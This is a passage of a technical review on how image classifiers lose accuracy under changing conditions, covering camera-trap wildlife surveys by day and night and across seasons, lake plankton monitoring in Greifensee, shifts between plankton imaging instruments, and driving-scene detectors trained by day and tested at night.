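A later experiment on the Caltech pictures, reported in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019), gives indirect evidence about light. The researchers had 44 pictures of deer among 13,553 training images, and about half of the 44 were taken at night. They added 100,000 computer-generated deer and varied the pose, lighting and animal model. For night scenes, they attached a spotlight to the simulated camera, matched the weak colours of real night pictures and put small reflective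 balls on the animals' eyes. Simulated night pictures reduced the error on deer at new sites more than any other variation did.

Beery and colleagues suggest that if all the simulated deer added to the training data appear in daylight, the network learns to associate deer with daytime and becomes less likely to recognise one at night. They recommend using the same share of night pictures for simulated animals as for real ones.

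In the best version, half of the added images were simulated scenes and half showed real deer cut out and pasted onto empty backgrounds. The error on deer at new sites fell by 54%, to 36%, even though the simulated deer formed a cluster in the network's features almost entirely separate from the real deer. A class can evidently occupy two separate regions of feature space without harm, as long as the classifier assigns both regions to it. The same could be true of deer in colour and infrared images.

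### Accuracy by day and by night

Inoshita and colleagues tested how the change in light between day and night affects recognition of a single species. They collected 12,642 cropped pictures of animals from farmland and woodland in three regions of Japan, 76% of them in infrared. A model trained on daytime colour pictures recognised 63% of the sika deer in night pictures, while one trained on night pictures recognised 75% of the deer in daytime pictures. The researchers excluded video clips from around twilight because their automatic sorting into colour and infrared could make mistakes then.

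It is hard to say how much the change of light reduced accuracy, because the paper gives no recall for deer when the model trains and tests in the same light. The paper concludes that moving from colour to infrared is harder than the reverse. This is plausible, since a network trained in colour may rely on a cue that disappears at night, but the night-trained model may simply have seen more deer, because the dataset has three infrared pictures for every colour one.

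Another of their tests suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the pretrained features and that training can remove it. They measured how well a model detects species it has never seen, using the chance that it rates an animal of a new species as more unfamiliar than one of a known species. With plain distance in pretrained features as the rating, this chance was 69% for all pictures and 59% for infrared pictures alone. A fully fine-tuned network with a different rating reached 95.5% and 94.6%. The drop from 69% to 59% may also arise because the new species include several birds, which are easier to tell apart from deer and raccoon dogs than other mammals are.

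Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, compared day and night on a larger scale, using 51,588 expert-labelled images in seven classes, including wild boar, red fox and badger. They tested two AI classifiers and a group of citizen scientists, and both approaches did worse on night images. Images labelled "empty" were also more likely to contain an animal if they were taken at night, so an ecologist who deletes "empty" images to save time would permanently lose the records of those animals.

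*The successes and pitfalls*, an older study from the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone, also found that a network trained on 16 classes did better by day and in dry weather. The difference may partly reflect which species are out at night, a problem that Santoro and colleagues largely avoid by scoring each class separately.

*ShadowWolf* found the opposite for wolves. It compared three detection methods on 806 daytime and 334 night images, and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were generally higher at night. By day, labellers marked many distant wolves that the detector missed, often identifying them from the pictures taken before and after. At night the flash did not reach distant wolves, so the test left out the hardest animals. This raised the score, although an ecologist would have recorded fewer wolves.

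### White coats and changing bodies

*Using remote cameras to measure seasonal molts* (Zimova, Barnard and colleagues, 2020) reports that 18 mammal and 3 bird species turn white for the winter in parts of their range. The moult takes one to two months each autumn and spring. Day length largely sets its timing, so when snow arrives late, a white hare sits on brown ground, a combination not found in typical summer or winter pictures.

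Zimova and colleagues measured how well people can judge the stage of the moult. They photographed captive snowshoe hares in outdoor pens, on a floor of brown and white mats, and showed 240 of the pictures to 18 people with training in ecology. These people were right 84% of the time when they chose between brown, half white and white, and 62% of the time when they chose between five stages. With three stages, accuracy was 94% for daytime pictures. Half of the pictures were taken at night, so accuracy for those must have been about 73%. A more expensive camera made almost no difference.

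Everyone in this experiment knew that the animal was a hare, so the results don't show how often a classifier would mistake a white hare for something else. No published study seems to have measured a species classifier's accuracy on the same species before, during and after a moult. The nearest evidence is that Markoff and colleagues found least weasels split into two clusters, but they grouped the images without labels, and a classifier trained only on brown weasels might do better or worse. The same gap exists for antlers, so it is unclear whether a model that learned red deer from autumn pictures of stags would recognise them in April.

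The gap matters for methods that assume animals' appearance stays the same. Rastikerdar and colleagues built their adaptation system on the observation that backgrounds change more often than the animals' appearance. For each of three Serengeti sites, they trained a small network on pictures from 154 other cameras and some early pictures from the site itself. Accuracy fell by 28.5, 8.7 and 24.1 points between the first and last thirds of the sites' records. The vegetation had changed at two of the sites, and the camera had moved at the third. The mix of species may also have changed, so the background may not account for all of the loss.

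Their remedy is to store cut-out pictures of animals on the device, paste them onto current photographs of the empty scene and train on the result. This needs no new pictures of animals, and it suits zebras, which look much the same all year. For snowshoe hares, pasting summer cut-outs onto winter photographs would produce brown hares on snow. Adding white cut-outs would be easy, but the device would also need to know which coat to use, and it couldn't reliably infer that from the background when the snow comes late.

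### Recognising the same bear in spring and autumn

Some systems identify individual animals, so each bear is its own class. Seasonal changes could cause more errors in these systems, because two bears look much more alike than a bear and a deer do. Cameras record seasonal changes in body shape. *Testing the use of remote cameras to index body condition* compared photographs of bears in southwestern Canada with measurements of live-captured brown bears. The photographs showed a gain in condition in late summer and autumn similar to that in the body fat measurements, but a smaller loss in spring.

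EPFL's *AI enables a who's who of brown bears in Alaska* describes PoseSwin, a system that a team from EPFL and Alaska Pacific University designed to handle seasonal changes in bears' appearance. The bears are thin and shaggy in spring, and by autumn they have shed their winter coats and gained a lot of weight on salmon. Because the head changes less than the body, the team combined features of the head with the animal's pose. PoseSwin clearly outperformed models that used pictures of the whole body or ignored the pose. The team trained it on nearly 73,000 pictures taken at McNeil River, and News From The States' *Ground-breaking brown bear research holds great promise* reports that it can recognise bears across seasons and years.

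This supports using the head rather than the body, but comparing methods does not measure how much accuracy falls between seasons. Measuring that would require training a model on spring pictures of each bear, then comparing its accuracy on other spring pictures with its accuracy on autumn ones. The approach also depends on knowing beforehand which part of the animal stays the same. In a hare that turns white, the only obvious constant is its shape.

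### Animals that the camera never recorded

The errors so far concern animals that were photographed, but an animal can also walk past without triggering the camera, and no classifier can identify an animal that was never photographed. The camera's heat sensor reacts when something in front of it is warmer or cooler than the background. On a hot afternoon, sunlit rocks and soil can be about as warm as the surface of a deer, so the sensor may miss the deer.

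Kaltenbach, Mosley and colleagues (2025), in *Can edge AI mitigate environmental effects on camera trap performance?*, measured such failures in Montana, just north of Yellowstone National Park. From mid-June to mid-September 2023, they ran groups of three cameras side by side at ten sites, two of which they later excluded because of faulty equipment. Each group had two common commercial models and a prototype with a small AI program that checked the heat signal for something alive before the camera took a picture. If one camera in a group recorded an animal during a two-minute window and its neighbour did not, the researchers counted a missed detection for the neighbour.

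As the air grew warmer, missed detections became more likely by day and less likely at night. Temperature had no effect around sunrise and sunset. Kaltenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to the heat contrast between animals and the ground. Warmer animals give off more radiation both day and night, but the sun heats the ground during the day, and by night it has cooled.

The prototype almost never took an empty picture on hot days, but it missed more animals. Its probability of missing an animal ranged from 0.20 to 0.80, compared with 0.05 to 0.50 for the other two cameras. Filtering before the picture is taken is riskier than filtering afterwards, because nobody can later check what the program rejected.

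The study also reports that the probability of recording an animal fell below 0.15 at 30°C or more, and in winds of 15 km/h or more. The calculation includes every window in which at least one of the three cameras fired, even if it fired at warm grass, and such false triggers became more common in the heat. Many animals also rest when it is hot or windy. The probability is therefore not the share of passing animals that a camera catches.

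The study must undercount misses, because it has no record of animals that all three cameras missed. It also covers only one summer. Missed detections at night rose as the air cooled, but the lowest temperature was −1°C, so it would be a guess to extend the trend to January, when animals have thicker fur and snow covers the ground.

### How errors reach wildlife estimates

Ecologists usually want to know which species live in an area, where they live and when they are active, rather than what is in a particular picture. Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, estimated these twice, once from expert labels and once from neural networks' labels. They used 176 cameras in the Maasai Mara in Kenya and 148 in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal. They also deliberately made the networks worse by mislabelling up to 50% of the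 training data or removing up to 99% of it.

The number of species per camera stayed close to the experts' count with up to 10% wrong labels, or with half the training data, because one correctly labelled picture is enough to put a species on the list.

Estimates for single species were less reliable. An occupancy model estimates how likely a species is to use a site, and how this depends on conditions such as the distance to roads and villages. Zebras, with 4,424 training images, were more common far from people in both the expert labels and the network labels. Grant's gazelles had only 543 training images and look like Thomson's gazelles, which had 5,580. The expert labels gave little evidence that Grant's gazelles responded to human settlements, but labels from many networks indicated a clear response, probably because they included Thomson's gazelles mislabelled as Grant's. In Nepal,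 no network reproduced the preference of the nilgai, a large antelope, for land outside the park.

Missed animals and false detections affect such a model very differently. Suppose a hare appears in five pictures in a week and the classifier has a 60% chance of recognising it in each. If the errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of finding the hare at least once. Now suppose the site has no hares, but the camera takes 200 pictures of foxes and the classifier mistakes 1% of foxes for hares. There is an 87% chance of at least one false hare, and a standard occupancy model treats that one picture as proof that hares use the site. Consistent with this, Santoro and colleagues found in a simulation that precision best predicted the accuracy of occupancy estimates.

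Activity patterns depend on many pictures taken at known times, so they are more sensitive to differences between day and night. In the study by Bevan and colleagues, the networks' patterns mostly overlapped with the experts' by 80% or more. When the weakened networks made errors, they mainly exaggerated daytime activity. Lower recall at night would produce this error, but the researchers did not measure recall separately for day and night.

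Each of their surveys lasted about two months, so they could not test how errors change with the seasons. Such changes can look like changes in population. Suppose 100 hares pass a camera in summer and another 100 in winter, and the classifier's recall is 90% in summer and 60% in winter. The ecologist counts 90 hares and then 60, which looks like a decline of one third. If the camera also fires for only 80% of the hares in summer and 60% in winter, the counts are 72 and 36, and the apparent decline is one half.

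A constant recall of 60% would be worse on average but less misleading. The ecologist would count 60 of 100 hares in both seasons and see no false decline, and if the population halved, the count would halve too. A constant number of false positives would still distort the trend. If the classifier also mistook 20 foxes for hares in each season, a decline from 100 hares to 50 would appear as a fall from 80 to 50, or 38% instead of 50%.

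One way around the problem is to compare winters only with other winters. Recall then cancels out if it is the same every year, but a winter with little snow may change both the background and the contrast with a white coat. The alternative is to measure recall in each season and divide the count by it, which turns both 90 and 60 back into 100. This requires many labelled pictures from the winter. With 100 labelled winter hares, the margin of error on a recall of 60% is about ten percentage points, so the corrected count could be anywhere from 86 to 119. This method corrects only for hares the classifier missed, because hares that did not trigger the camera are missing from the labelled pictures too.

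## Lake plankton photographed by one camera through the year

Plankton are small organisms that drift in lakes and seas. Phytoplankton live on light, as plants do, and many zooplankton, which are tiny animals, graze on them. Ecologists count plankton to judge the health of a lake and to notice algal blooms early. Underwater cameras take far more pictures than experts can sort, so ecologists increasingly rely on classifiers, many of which score above 90% in tests. In a 2024 preprint later published in *Limnology and Oceanography: Methods*, Chen and colleagues at the Swiss water research institute Eawag checked how well such scores hold up in routine use. They also estimated how much of the drop in score came from changes in class frequency, which the wildlife studies had not determined.

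### A fixed camera and ten test days

The camera hangs three metres deep in Greifensee, a Swiss lake. It takes one picture per second for ten minutes of every hour. The researchers used only one picture in six to avoid repeated images of the same animal. Each picture shows several objects, between 0.1 and 10 millimetres long, on a black background, and the system cuts them out as separate images. The training collection, ZooLake2.0, contains 29,499 of these images in 35 classes. Most classes are zooplankton, such as the water flea *Daphnia*. Others are algal colonies, fish, dirt, and objects that the experts could not identify.

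Chen and colleagues split this collection at random, with 80% for training, 5% for choosing between models and 15% for an ordinary test. They then labelled pictures from ten further days at different times of year. For each day they drew pictures evenly from five hours between 1:00 and 21:00 and labelled a random 1,000, or all of them if there were fewer. They avoided algal blooms because a few species would have dominated the test.

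The camera, its depth and its station stayed the same throughout. A new camera would have changed the resolution and colours, and a new depth would have changed the light and the mix of species. Either change could lower accuracy, making it impossible to tell how much of the loss was due to the lake itself. An ageing camera could have the same effect, so the researchers took the ten days from a two-year gap in the training collection. The training pictures therefore show the camera's condition both before and after those days, which matters if the lens slowly became dirty.

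The pictures date from June 2018 to August 2022, according to the data release by Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024). The test design makes the task easier than real monitoring, because the model was trained on pictures of the lake from both sides of the gap. A loss of accuracy in this test is therefore more worrying than the same loss after a move to another lake.

MobileNet, a small network suited to modest computers, classified 92% of the ordinary test pictures correctly but only 77% of the pictures from the ten days. The other seven types of network also did worse on those days. Results varied a lot from day to day. On one day, algal filaments, which MobileNet classifies well, dominated the pictures, so its accuracy was high. But its F1 score averaged over all classes was low that day, partly because most other classes had very few pictures.

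### How much of the loss class frequencies explain

To separate the two kinds of shift, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy they would expect if only the class frequencies had changed. Let r(y) be the recall for class y on the ordinary test set, and p(y) the share of that class on a new day. The expected accuracy is

A_exp = Σ_y p(y) r(y)

In the first section's example of foxes and hares, the expected accuracy after the mix changes is 83%, but the measured accuracy is 59%. Lower recall for the white hares explains the 24-point difference.

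In Greifensee, the mix of classes changed from day to day, but measured accuracy was systematically lower than expected from that change alone. The gap was about as large as the whole drop in accuracy from the ordinary test to the ten days, so class-frequency shift explains little of the drop. Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to appearance shift.

The calculation is good evidence that class frequencies are not the main cause. But it shows only that recall fell within classes, which can happen even if no species looks different from one month to the next.

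One alternative cause is the way people assemble a training collection. They may search for rare species, throw away junk and leave out pictures they are unsure about. Chen and colleagues list such biased sampling as a source of dataset shift. For the ten days, the experts instead labelled a random sample of the camera's pictures. If the training collection contains too few difficult pictures, the ordinary test is too easy, and recall would fall on any random day. The researchers added junk pictures to ZooLake2.0 to bring it closer to a typical day. They also found that cut-off and blurred organisms were about as common in the collection as on the ten days. But pictures can also be difficult for other reasons, such as an unusual angle or two organisms stuck together.

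The random split may also have inflated the 92%, because it can place pictures from the same hour in both the training set and the ordinary test set. The ten days have no such overlap with the training set. A useful control would be to label one complete day from outside the two-year gap and keep all its pictures out of training. If accuracy on that day were also about 77%, selection and the random split would be a more likely explanation for the drop than a change in the lake.

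Mixed classes complicate the attribution further. The class "unknown" contains many kinds of objects. Suppose half are specks, with 90% recall, and half are fragments, with 50% recall, so the class as a whole has 70% recall. If fragments rise to 90% of the class, its recall falls to 54%, although specks and fragments look the same as before. The calculation counts this as an appearance shift because the change in frequency happens inside a class. The same can happen in a species whose young and adults look different. Chen and colleagues still found a loss after merging similar classes, but broader classes are even more mixed, so testing this explanation would require splitting the classes.

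### The features and classes that suffered most

To find out what had changed in the images, the researchers measured 67 features of each one, such as size, outline and spread of colours. For each feature, they calculated the Hellinger distance between the training images and each test day's images, then checked how steeply the F1 score fell as this distance grew. They call this slope the sensitivity.

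No single measurement stood out. The slopes were steepest for measurements of colour, shape, size, blur and orientation, while image noise mattered less. Blur had a steep slope even though its overall distribution had hardly changed, because the slope measures how much accuracy falls for a given change in blur, not how much blur actually changed. Because there were only ten test days and many measurements rise and fall together, the slopes are more useful for suggesting remedies than for identifying causes.

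The losses differed greatly between classes. MobileNet recognised nauplii, the larvae of small crustaceans, almost as well on the ten days as before. Its performance dropped clearly on *Eudiaptomus*, a small crustacean, and most on "unknown". Among the classes with enough pictures to calculate a slope, "unknown", the colony-forming alga *Dinobryon* and the rotifer *Keratella cochlearis* were the most sensitive. *Dinobryon* and *Keratella* became much less sensitive in the researchers' final model, so the network and its training were at least partly responsible.

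### Which remedies worked

The researchers used the sensitivities to choose how to vary the training pictures. They randomly blurred, sheared, cropped or tilted the pictures and changed their colours. This targeted augmentation gave MobileNet its best results on all ten days. It scored about the same as simpler augmentation on the ordinary test set, so that test alone would have given little reason to choose it.

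They also compared eight network types and chose BEiT, a larger transformer network. They trained it three times, which gave three slightly different models, and combined the models' confidences in an ensemble by taking the geometric mean. This mean is more sensitive to a single low confidence than the ordinary mean is. If two models give a class 90% and the third gives it 1%, the ordinary mean is 60% but the geometric mean is 20%. They also ran each model on four rotated copies of every test picture and averaged the results, because a water flea can appear at any angle.

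| Version of BEiT | Accuracy on the ten days | F1 score, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 78.2% | 67.3% |
| With targeted augmentation | 79.3% | 71.6% |
| With four rotations | 79.5% | 70.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 82.1% | 70.4% |
| All three changes | 82.9% | 76.1% |

The ensemble provides most of the gain in accuracy, while targeted augmentation contributes more to the averaged F1 score. Even with all three changes, accuracy is nine points below the much smaller MobileNet's score on the ordinary test. Most of the remaining errors are confusions between "unknown" and a catch-all class for rotifers, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the "unknown" objects are rotifers.

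The 83% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the network and the remedies based on results from the same ten days. They acknowledge this and plan to test the model on new random days.

Adjusting the colours of each picture to match the training set did not help, although the spread of colour was among the sensitive measurements. Accepting only answers with a confidence above 90% raised average precision from 78% to 92%, but the model then classified only 63% of the pictures, and average recall fell from 82% to 64%. An ecologist who counts species this way would undercount species that are hard for the model to classify.

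An operator could have noticed the problem without labels, because the model's average confidence was lower on the ten days than on the ordinary test set, and days with lower confidence also had lower accuracy. The size of the loss was harder to estimate. The distance between a new day's unlabelled pictures and the training pictures gave only a rough idea of the fall in F1 score and was a poor guide to accuracy.

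### Counting species with an imperfect classifier

Wrong labels can cancel out when an ecologist only needs the total for each group. If a classifier labels ten water fleas as rotifers and ten rotifers as water fleas, it has made twenty mistakes, but both totals are correct.

Chen and colleagues measured errors in the counts with the Bray-Curtis dissimilarity. If n(y) is the true number of pictures in class y and n̂(y) the number the classifier reports, it is

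D = Σ_y |n̂(y) − n(y)| / Σ_y [n̂(y) + n(y)]

For a fixed set of pictures, D is the share that would have to change class to make every count correct. The final model put 17% of the pictures from the ten days in the wrong class, but D was 8.6%, so about half of the errors cancelled. D mostly reflects the common classes. Averaged over all classes, the relative error in a class's count was 26%, which would be too much for many studies of a single rare species.

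Let p be the true share of a species, r its recall, and f the share of all other pictures that the classifier mistakes for it. The share that the classifier reports is then, on average,

q = r p + f (1 − p) = f + (r − f) p

If r and f stay constant, q changes linearly with p, so its peaks and troughs come at the right times even though its level is wrong. Larger samples reduce the random scatter around this line but don't correct for changes in r or f. Such changes can look like changes in the population, as with the white hares, for which recall fell in winter.

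Solving the equation for p gives a correction known as the adjusted count:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose recall (r) is 90% and the false positive rate (f) is 5% on the ordinary test set, and a species makes up 100 of 1,000 new pictures. The classifier assigns 135 pictures to the species, and the correction reduces this to the true 100. If the species looks different and recall falls to 60%, the classifier assigns it 105 pictures, which is nearly right because missed pictures and false alarms almost cancel out. The correction still uses a recall of 90%, so it lowers the count to 65.

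Chen and colleagues tried several corrections of this type, and none improved on simple counting overall. This fits their conclusion that recall had changed.

An older benchmark, *Quantification in-the-wild* (Beijbom, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015), used 3.3 million labelled pictures taken between 2006 and 2013 by an instrument off Martha's Vineyard, an island in Massachusetts. It tested on 21 random hours from 2014. By contrast, these hours differed mostly in class frequency, and corrections reduced the errors in the counts. Starting with the training set's class frequencies, the best correction calculates the probability of each class for every new picture. It averages these probabilities to get new frequencies and repeats the calculation until they settle. With this method, the average Bray-Curtis dissimilarity was 4.7%.

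On photographs of Caribbean coral reefs, where appearance also varied from place to place, the same corrections gave worse counts than simple counting did. The plankton pictures may have changed less in appearance because eight years of training data already covered most of what the instrument would record in 2014. Greifensee had less than a hundredth as many pictures.

An ecologist who does not know which kind of shift to expect can label a few new pictures. Beijbom and colleagues continued training their network on a mixture of old pictures and a small random sample from each new set. The dissimilarity for plankton was 4.1% with 25 labelled pictures per set and 3.7% with 50. Counting hand-labelled pictures alone would have taken about 150 labels per set to reach 4.7%. Continued training also worked well on the coral reefs.

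### When the instrument changes

The Greifensee pictures all came from one camera, but many monitoring programmes use different instruments or replace them. Batrakhanov, Eerola and colleagues (2024), in *DAPlankton*, isolated the effect of the instrument by growing 15 species of phytoplankton in separate laboratory cultures. They ran every culture through three instruments, the Imaging FlowCytobot, the CytoSense and the FlowCam, and obtained 47,471 pictures. The correct labels were known almost for certain because each culture contained one species, and season and location could not affect the pictures because the cultures were grown in a laboratory.

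They trained networks on labelled pictures from one instrument and tested them on pictures from another. The table gives the accuracy of AlexNet, an older and fairly simple network, without adaptation and with two adaptation methods that use unlabelled pictures from the second instrument.

| Training instrument → test instrument | No adaptation | CDAN | Deep MEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowCytobot → CytoSense | 64.5% | 84.7% | 81.3% |
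| CytoSense → FlowCytobot | 51.6% | 86.9% | 87.7% |
| FlowCytobot → FlowCam | 31.7% | 29.6% | 54.8% |
| FlowCam → FlowCytobot | 38.5% | 44.7% | 71.3% |
| CytoSense → FlowCam | 19.0% | 17.9% | 47.4% |
| FlowCam → CytoSense | 25.9% | 33.6% | 45.5% |

Without adaptation, ResNet-18, a deeper network, reached only 6.3% accuracy when trained on CytoSense pictures and tested on FlowCam pictures of the same cultures. Random guessing among the 15 species would be right about 7% of the time. Batrakhanov and colleagues suggest that the deeper network may have learned more features specific to one instrument. They don't report accuracy for training and testing on the same instrument, so the exact loss is unknown, but it must be far larger than the 15 points in Greifensee if the species are at all easy to tell apart. The number of pictures per species differs somewhat between instruments, but too little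 to explain results this low.

CDAN trains the network to produce features that a second network cannot use to identify the instrument. This works well between the FlowCytobot and the CytoSense, whose pictures look similar, but sometimes lowers accuracy with the FlowCam, which uses a colour camera. This is probably because the method has no species labels for the new pictures, so it can make the two instruments' features overlap while matching one species with another. Deep MEDA works better when the instruments differ greatly, but even its best results include many errors.

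Deep MEDA also lost its advantage on natural samples from the Baltic Sea, which covered 31 classes and two instruments. AlexNet scored 51.1% without adaptation, 51.9% with Deep MEDA and 76.3% with CDAN when transferred from FlowCytobot to CytoSense pictures. The two sets of pictures differ in more than the instrument. The CytoSense pictures come from July and August 2020 only, and one group of cyanobacteria makes up 24% of the FlowCytobot pictures but under 1% of the CytoSense ones. The sea samples are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to change equipment in practice, but the laboratory cultures better isolate the effect of the instrument.

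Newer methods are designed to cover several instruments from the start. *A Step Toward Instrument-Agnostic Plankton Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for the classes shared by the FlowCytobot and the FlowCam. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Fine-Grained Plankton Recognition* (2025) reports that accuracy on a new dataset improves further when pretraining also includes unlabelled pictures from that dataset.

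*Planktonzilla* (Contreras, Valenzuela and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest such collection, combining 17.4 million images from 13 imaging systems under standardised labels. About 3.7 million of the images show plankton, in 602 classes. The best network trained on these images reached an average F1 score of 87% at species level. BioCLIP 2 reached 1.3% without training on plankton and 22% with five labelled examples per class. It had done well on camera-trap animals when it could choose from a short list of local species. General knowledge of what organisms look like evidently transfers poorly to microscopic ones.

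The 87% does not measure how well the network handles a new instrument, because the random split put pictures from every source in both the training and test sets. Contreras and colleagues kept four whole collections out of training, but they tested only on 220 classes that were new to the network, so how well it recognises a familiar species through an unfamiliar instrument is still unknown. The researchers could find out with the same data by removing one instrument from training and testing on the species it shares with the others. They discourage uncritical use of their models to estimate plankton communities in regions or with instruments that the collection covers poorly.

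### From single pictures to blooms

In *Toward AI-Driven Phytoplankton Event Detection from Image Classification* (October 2026), Rohan, Shayan and colleagues asked whether a classifier's counts can reveal when certain phytoplankton become unusually common. They used 77,271 FlowCytobot pictures from the Gulf of Naples, with eight groups of phytoplankton as targets and all other pictures in a background class. They split the data by recording session (all pictures from one place on one day), so that no session was in both the training and test sets.

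The chosen network classified 91.7% of the test pictures correctly. The researchers then compared the network's and the experts' figures for the share of target pictures in each session. These figures differed by 4.3 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers conclude that grouping pictures by session greatly reduces the effect of individual errors.

However, the correlation covers all 76 sessions, and only 11 of them were in the test set. The network had trained on most of the others, so its labels there were probably better than they would be on new data. The correlation for the 11 test sessions alone would be more informative.

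The network also tended to overestimate the target share. It was more than five percentage points too high in 21 sessions and too low by that much in only one. Its precision and recall on the test pictures show the same bias. It found 93.2% of the target pictures, but only 79.4% of the pictures it labelled as targets were correct, so its total was 0.932/0.794 times the true number, or about 17% too high.

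The network's counts are better at showing when the target groups increase than how common they are. Rohan and colleagues describe the remaining errors as mostly short-term noise, because the correlation rose when they combined several sessions. But a constant error does not affect correlation. Averaging seven sessions raised the typical difference from 4.3 to 4.9 points, though only nine of these longer windows were usable. If the errors were independent noise around zero, the difference would have fallen below 2 points.

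To test event detection, the researchers marked a session as elevated if its target share reached the top quarter of earlier values at the same place. Two of the 11 test sessions were elevated according to the experts' labels, and the network identified both with no false alarms. A method that catches only half of all events would catch two out of two a quarter of the time. The data contain no independent record of blooms, so an "event" here is only a high share of target pictures.

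The same researchers tested their classifiers on pictures from Swedish waters, taken with the same type of instrument. How they resized the pictures had a surprisingly large effect. When they stretched every picture to a square, a small network scored 96.5% in Naples and 9.7% in Sweden. When they kept each organism's proportions and filled the empty space with background, it scored 94.6% and 66.4%. As in Greifensee, the ordinary test did not show which version would work better elsewhere.

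Much of the improvement to 66.4% may come from one species. The Swedish test covers four species, and by the published picture counts, one diatom makes up 65% of it, so a classifier that always named this diatom would score almost as well. The F1 score averaged over the four species rose from 28% to 59%, which is better evidence of a real gain. But the researchers used the Swedish results to choose the resizing method, so these results are not a fully independent test.

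They calculated the share of target pictures per session only for Naples, so they did not test whether grouping pictures also keeps the counts reliable after a move to new waters. The equation for q suggests that it may not. Suppose recall falls to 50% and the classifier mistakes 15% of the background for target species. If the true share of target species then rises from 5% to 40%, the reported share rises only from about 17% to 29%. An eightfold increase would look like less than a doubling, and an alarm threshold set in Naples could miss it. To correct the counts, an ecologist would need to measure r and f again with labelled pictures from the new waters.

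## Object detectors trained by day and used at night

At night, a car's camera receives far less light than by day, but it has to detect the same classes, such as pedestrians and vehicles. Night is easy to study because researchers can sort driving images into day and night using little more than the time each was taken.

### What darkness does to a picture

A camera measures light by counting photons, and the count varies by chance, which appears as noise in the picture. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the noise is typically about √N. A pixel on a pedestrian's coat that receives 10,000 photons by day varies by about 100, or 1%. If it receives 100 photons at night, it varies by about 10, or 10%. The camera brightens the dark picture electronically, but this amplifies the noise too. At night, the outline of an arm that a detector could use by day may be weaker than the noise.

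A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A car crossing in front of the camera at 50 km/h travels 1.4 cm during a 1/1000-second exposure and 46 cm during a 1/30-second exposure. The camera moves too, so even a pedestrian standing at the roadside may look blurred.

Artificial light also changes which parts of an object are bright. By day, the sky lights a car from above, so its roof is bright and the road beneath it is dark. At night, an oncoming car may appear as two overexposed spots with almost nothing visible between them. Dipped headlights can light a pedestrian's legs and leave the head in the dark. Coloured street lamps and image noise make colours less reliable. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020) argue in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* that night is harder for a network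 than fog, and give these different patterns of light as an example.

Some of this is a change in appearance and some is a loss of signal. The same paper gives a rough idea of the loss. For the Dark Zurich dataset, annotators first marked the regions of each night picture that they could identify with certainty, then labelled more after looking at a daytime picture of the same place. They needed the daytime pictures to identify about a quarter of the 367 million labelled pixels.

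A daytime picture of the same place can show a building that is hard to see at night, but not a pedestrian who was there only at night. People hidden by darkness are therefore probably missing from the labels, and overlooking them does not lower a network's score. Night scores for pedestrians may therefore be too high, as may scores for wolves when the flash did not reach the distant ones.

### Five training sets and one night test

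BDD100K (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 videos, each 40 seconds long, uploaded by drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Annotators drew boxes around objects of ten classes in one frame per video. About as many videos were filmed at night as during the day.

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) used this collection to measure how many night images a detector needs. Xu trained YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, on five sets of 40,000 images with different shares of night images, and tested each version on the same set of night images. The score is mean average precision, which counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the annotated box by at least half. The last column gives the score after Xu added day images that a program had converted into night images.

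| Day images | Night images | Score at night | With translated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8% | 37.9% |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5% | 45.7% |

The first 5,000 night images add 10.1 points, and the next 15,000 add only 3.6 more. Xu trained every version with the same random seed and for only 20 passes through the data, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

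Xu reports only the average over the ten classes, so it is unknown whether detection improved as much for pedestrians as for cars. Xu also reports no scores on day images. The results therefore show how much training on night images helps at night, but not how much worse the detector performs at night than by day, or whether the versions trained on fewer day images got worse by day.

Yu and colleagues filled part of this gap by training a different detector on 30,000 images taken during the day, at other times, or from a random mix. Their scores are lower throughout because their metric averages over stricter overlap requirements.

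| Training images | Score by day | Score at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times only | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained by day scores seven points lower on images taken outside daytime, but one trained entirely on non-daytime images scores only 1.7 points better on them. Most of the seven-point drop therefore has a cause other than a lack of night images in training. Objects may be harder to detect in dark images, and a different mix of objects can also lower the score.

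Night images helped far more in Xu's experiment, where replacing half the training set with them added 13.7 points. The two experiments' scores are not directly comparable, and Yu and colleagues' second group includes dawn and dusk images, which look more like day than night images do. Xu also trained a small detector only briefly, which may have made the lack of night images more harmful. In both experiments, training on a mixture worked well at night. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the daytime score by about one point.

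### Translating day into night

Labelling boxes takes time, so Xu also tried to make night images from labelled day images. The method, CycleGAN, learns from separate sets of day and night images, which need not show the same places. One network, the generator, turns day images into night images, while a second is trained to distinguish the results from real night images. The two improve by being trained against each other. A second pair of networks learns to turn night images into day images.

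Adversarial training alone would allow the generator to turn every street into the same convincing night scene. CycleGAN therefore also translates the night picture back into day and penalises the difference between F(G(x)) and x, where x is the original day picture, G the translation into night and F the translation into day. Cars and lamp posts mostly stay where they were, so the bounding boxes from the day picture still fit the translated one.

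When the detector's training set had no real night images, translated images raised its score from 31.8% to 37.9%. The gain shrank as the share of real night images grew, falling to 0.2 points in the evenly split set. Some translated images had flaws, such as green noise in the sky.

The version in the first row still depended on real night images, because Xu trained CycleGAN on 4,386 of them, but these did not need bounding boxes. A detector trained with 5,000 labelled night images reached 41.9%, so a similar number of night images added about ten points with labels and six without. The number of translated images in each training set is unclear, and a larger set would also have meant longer training.

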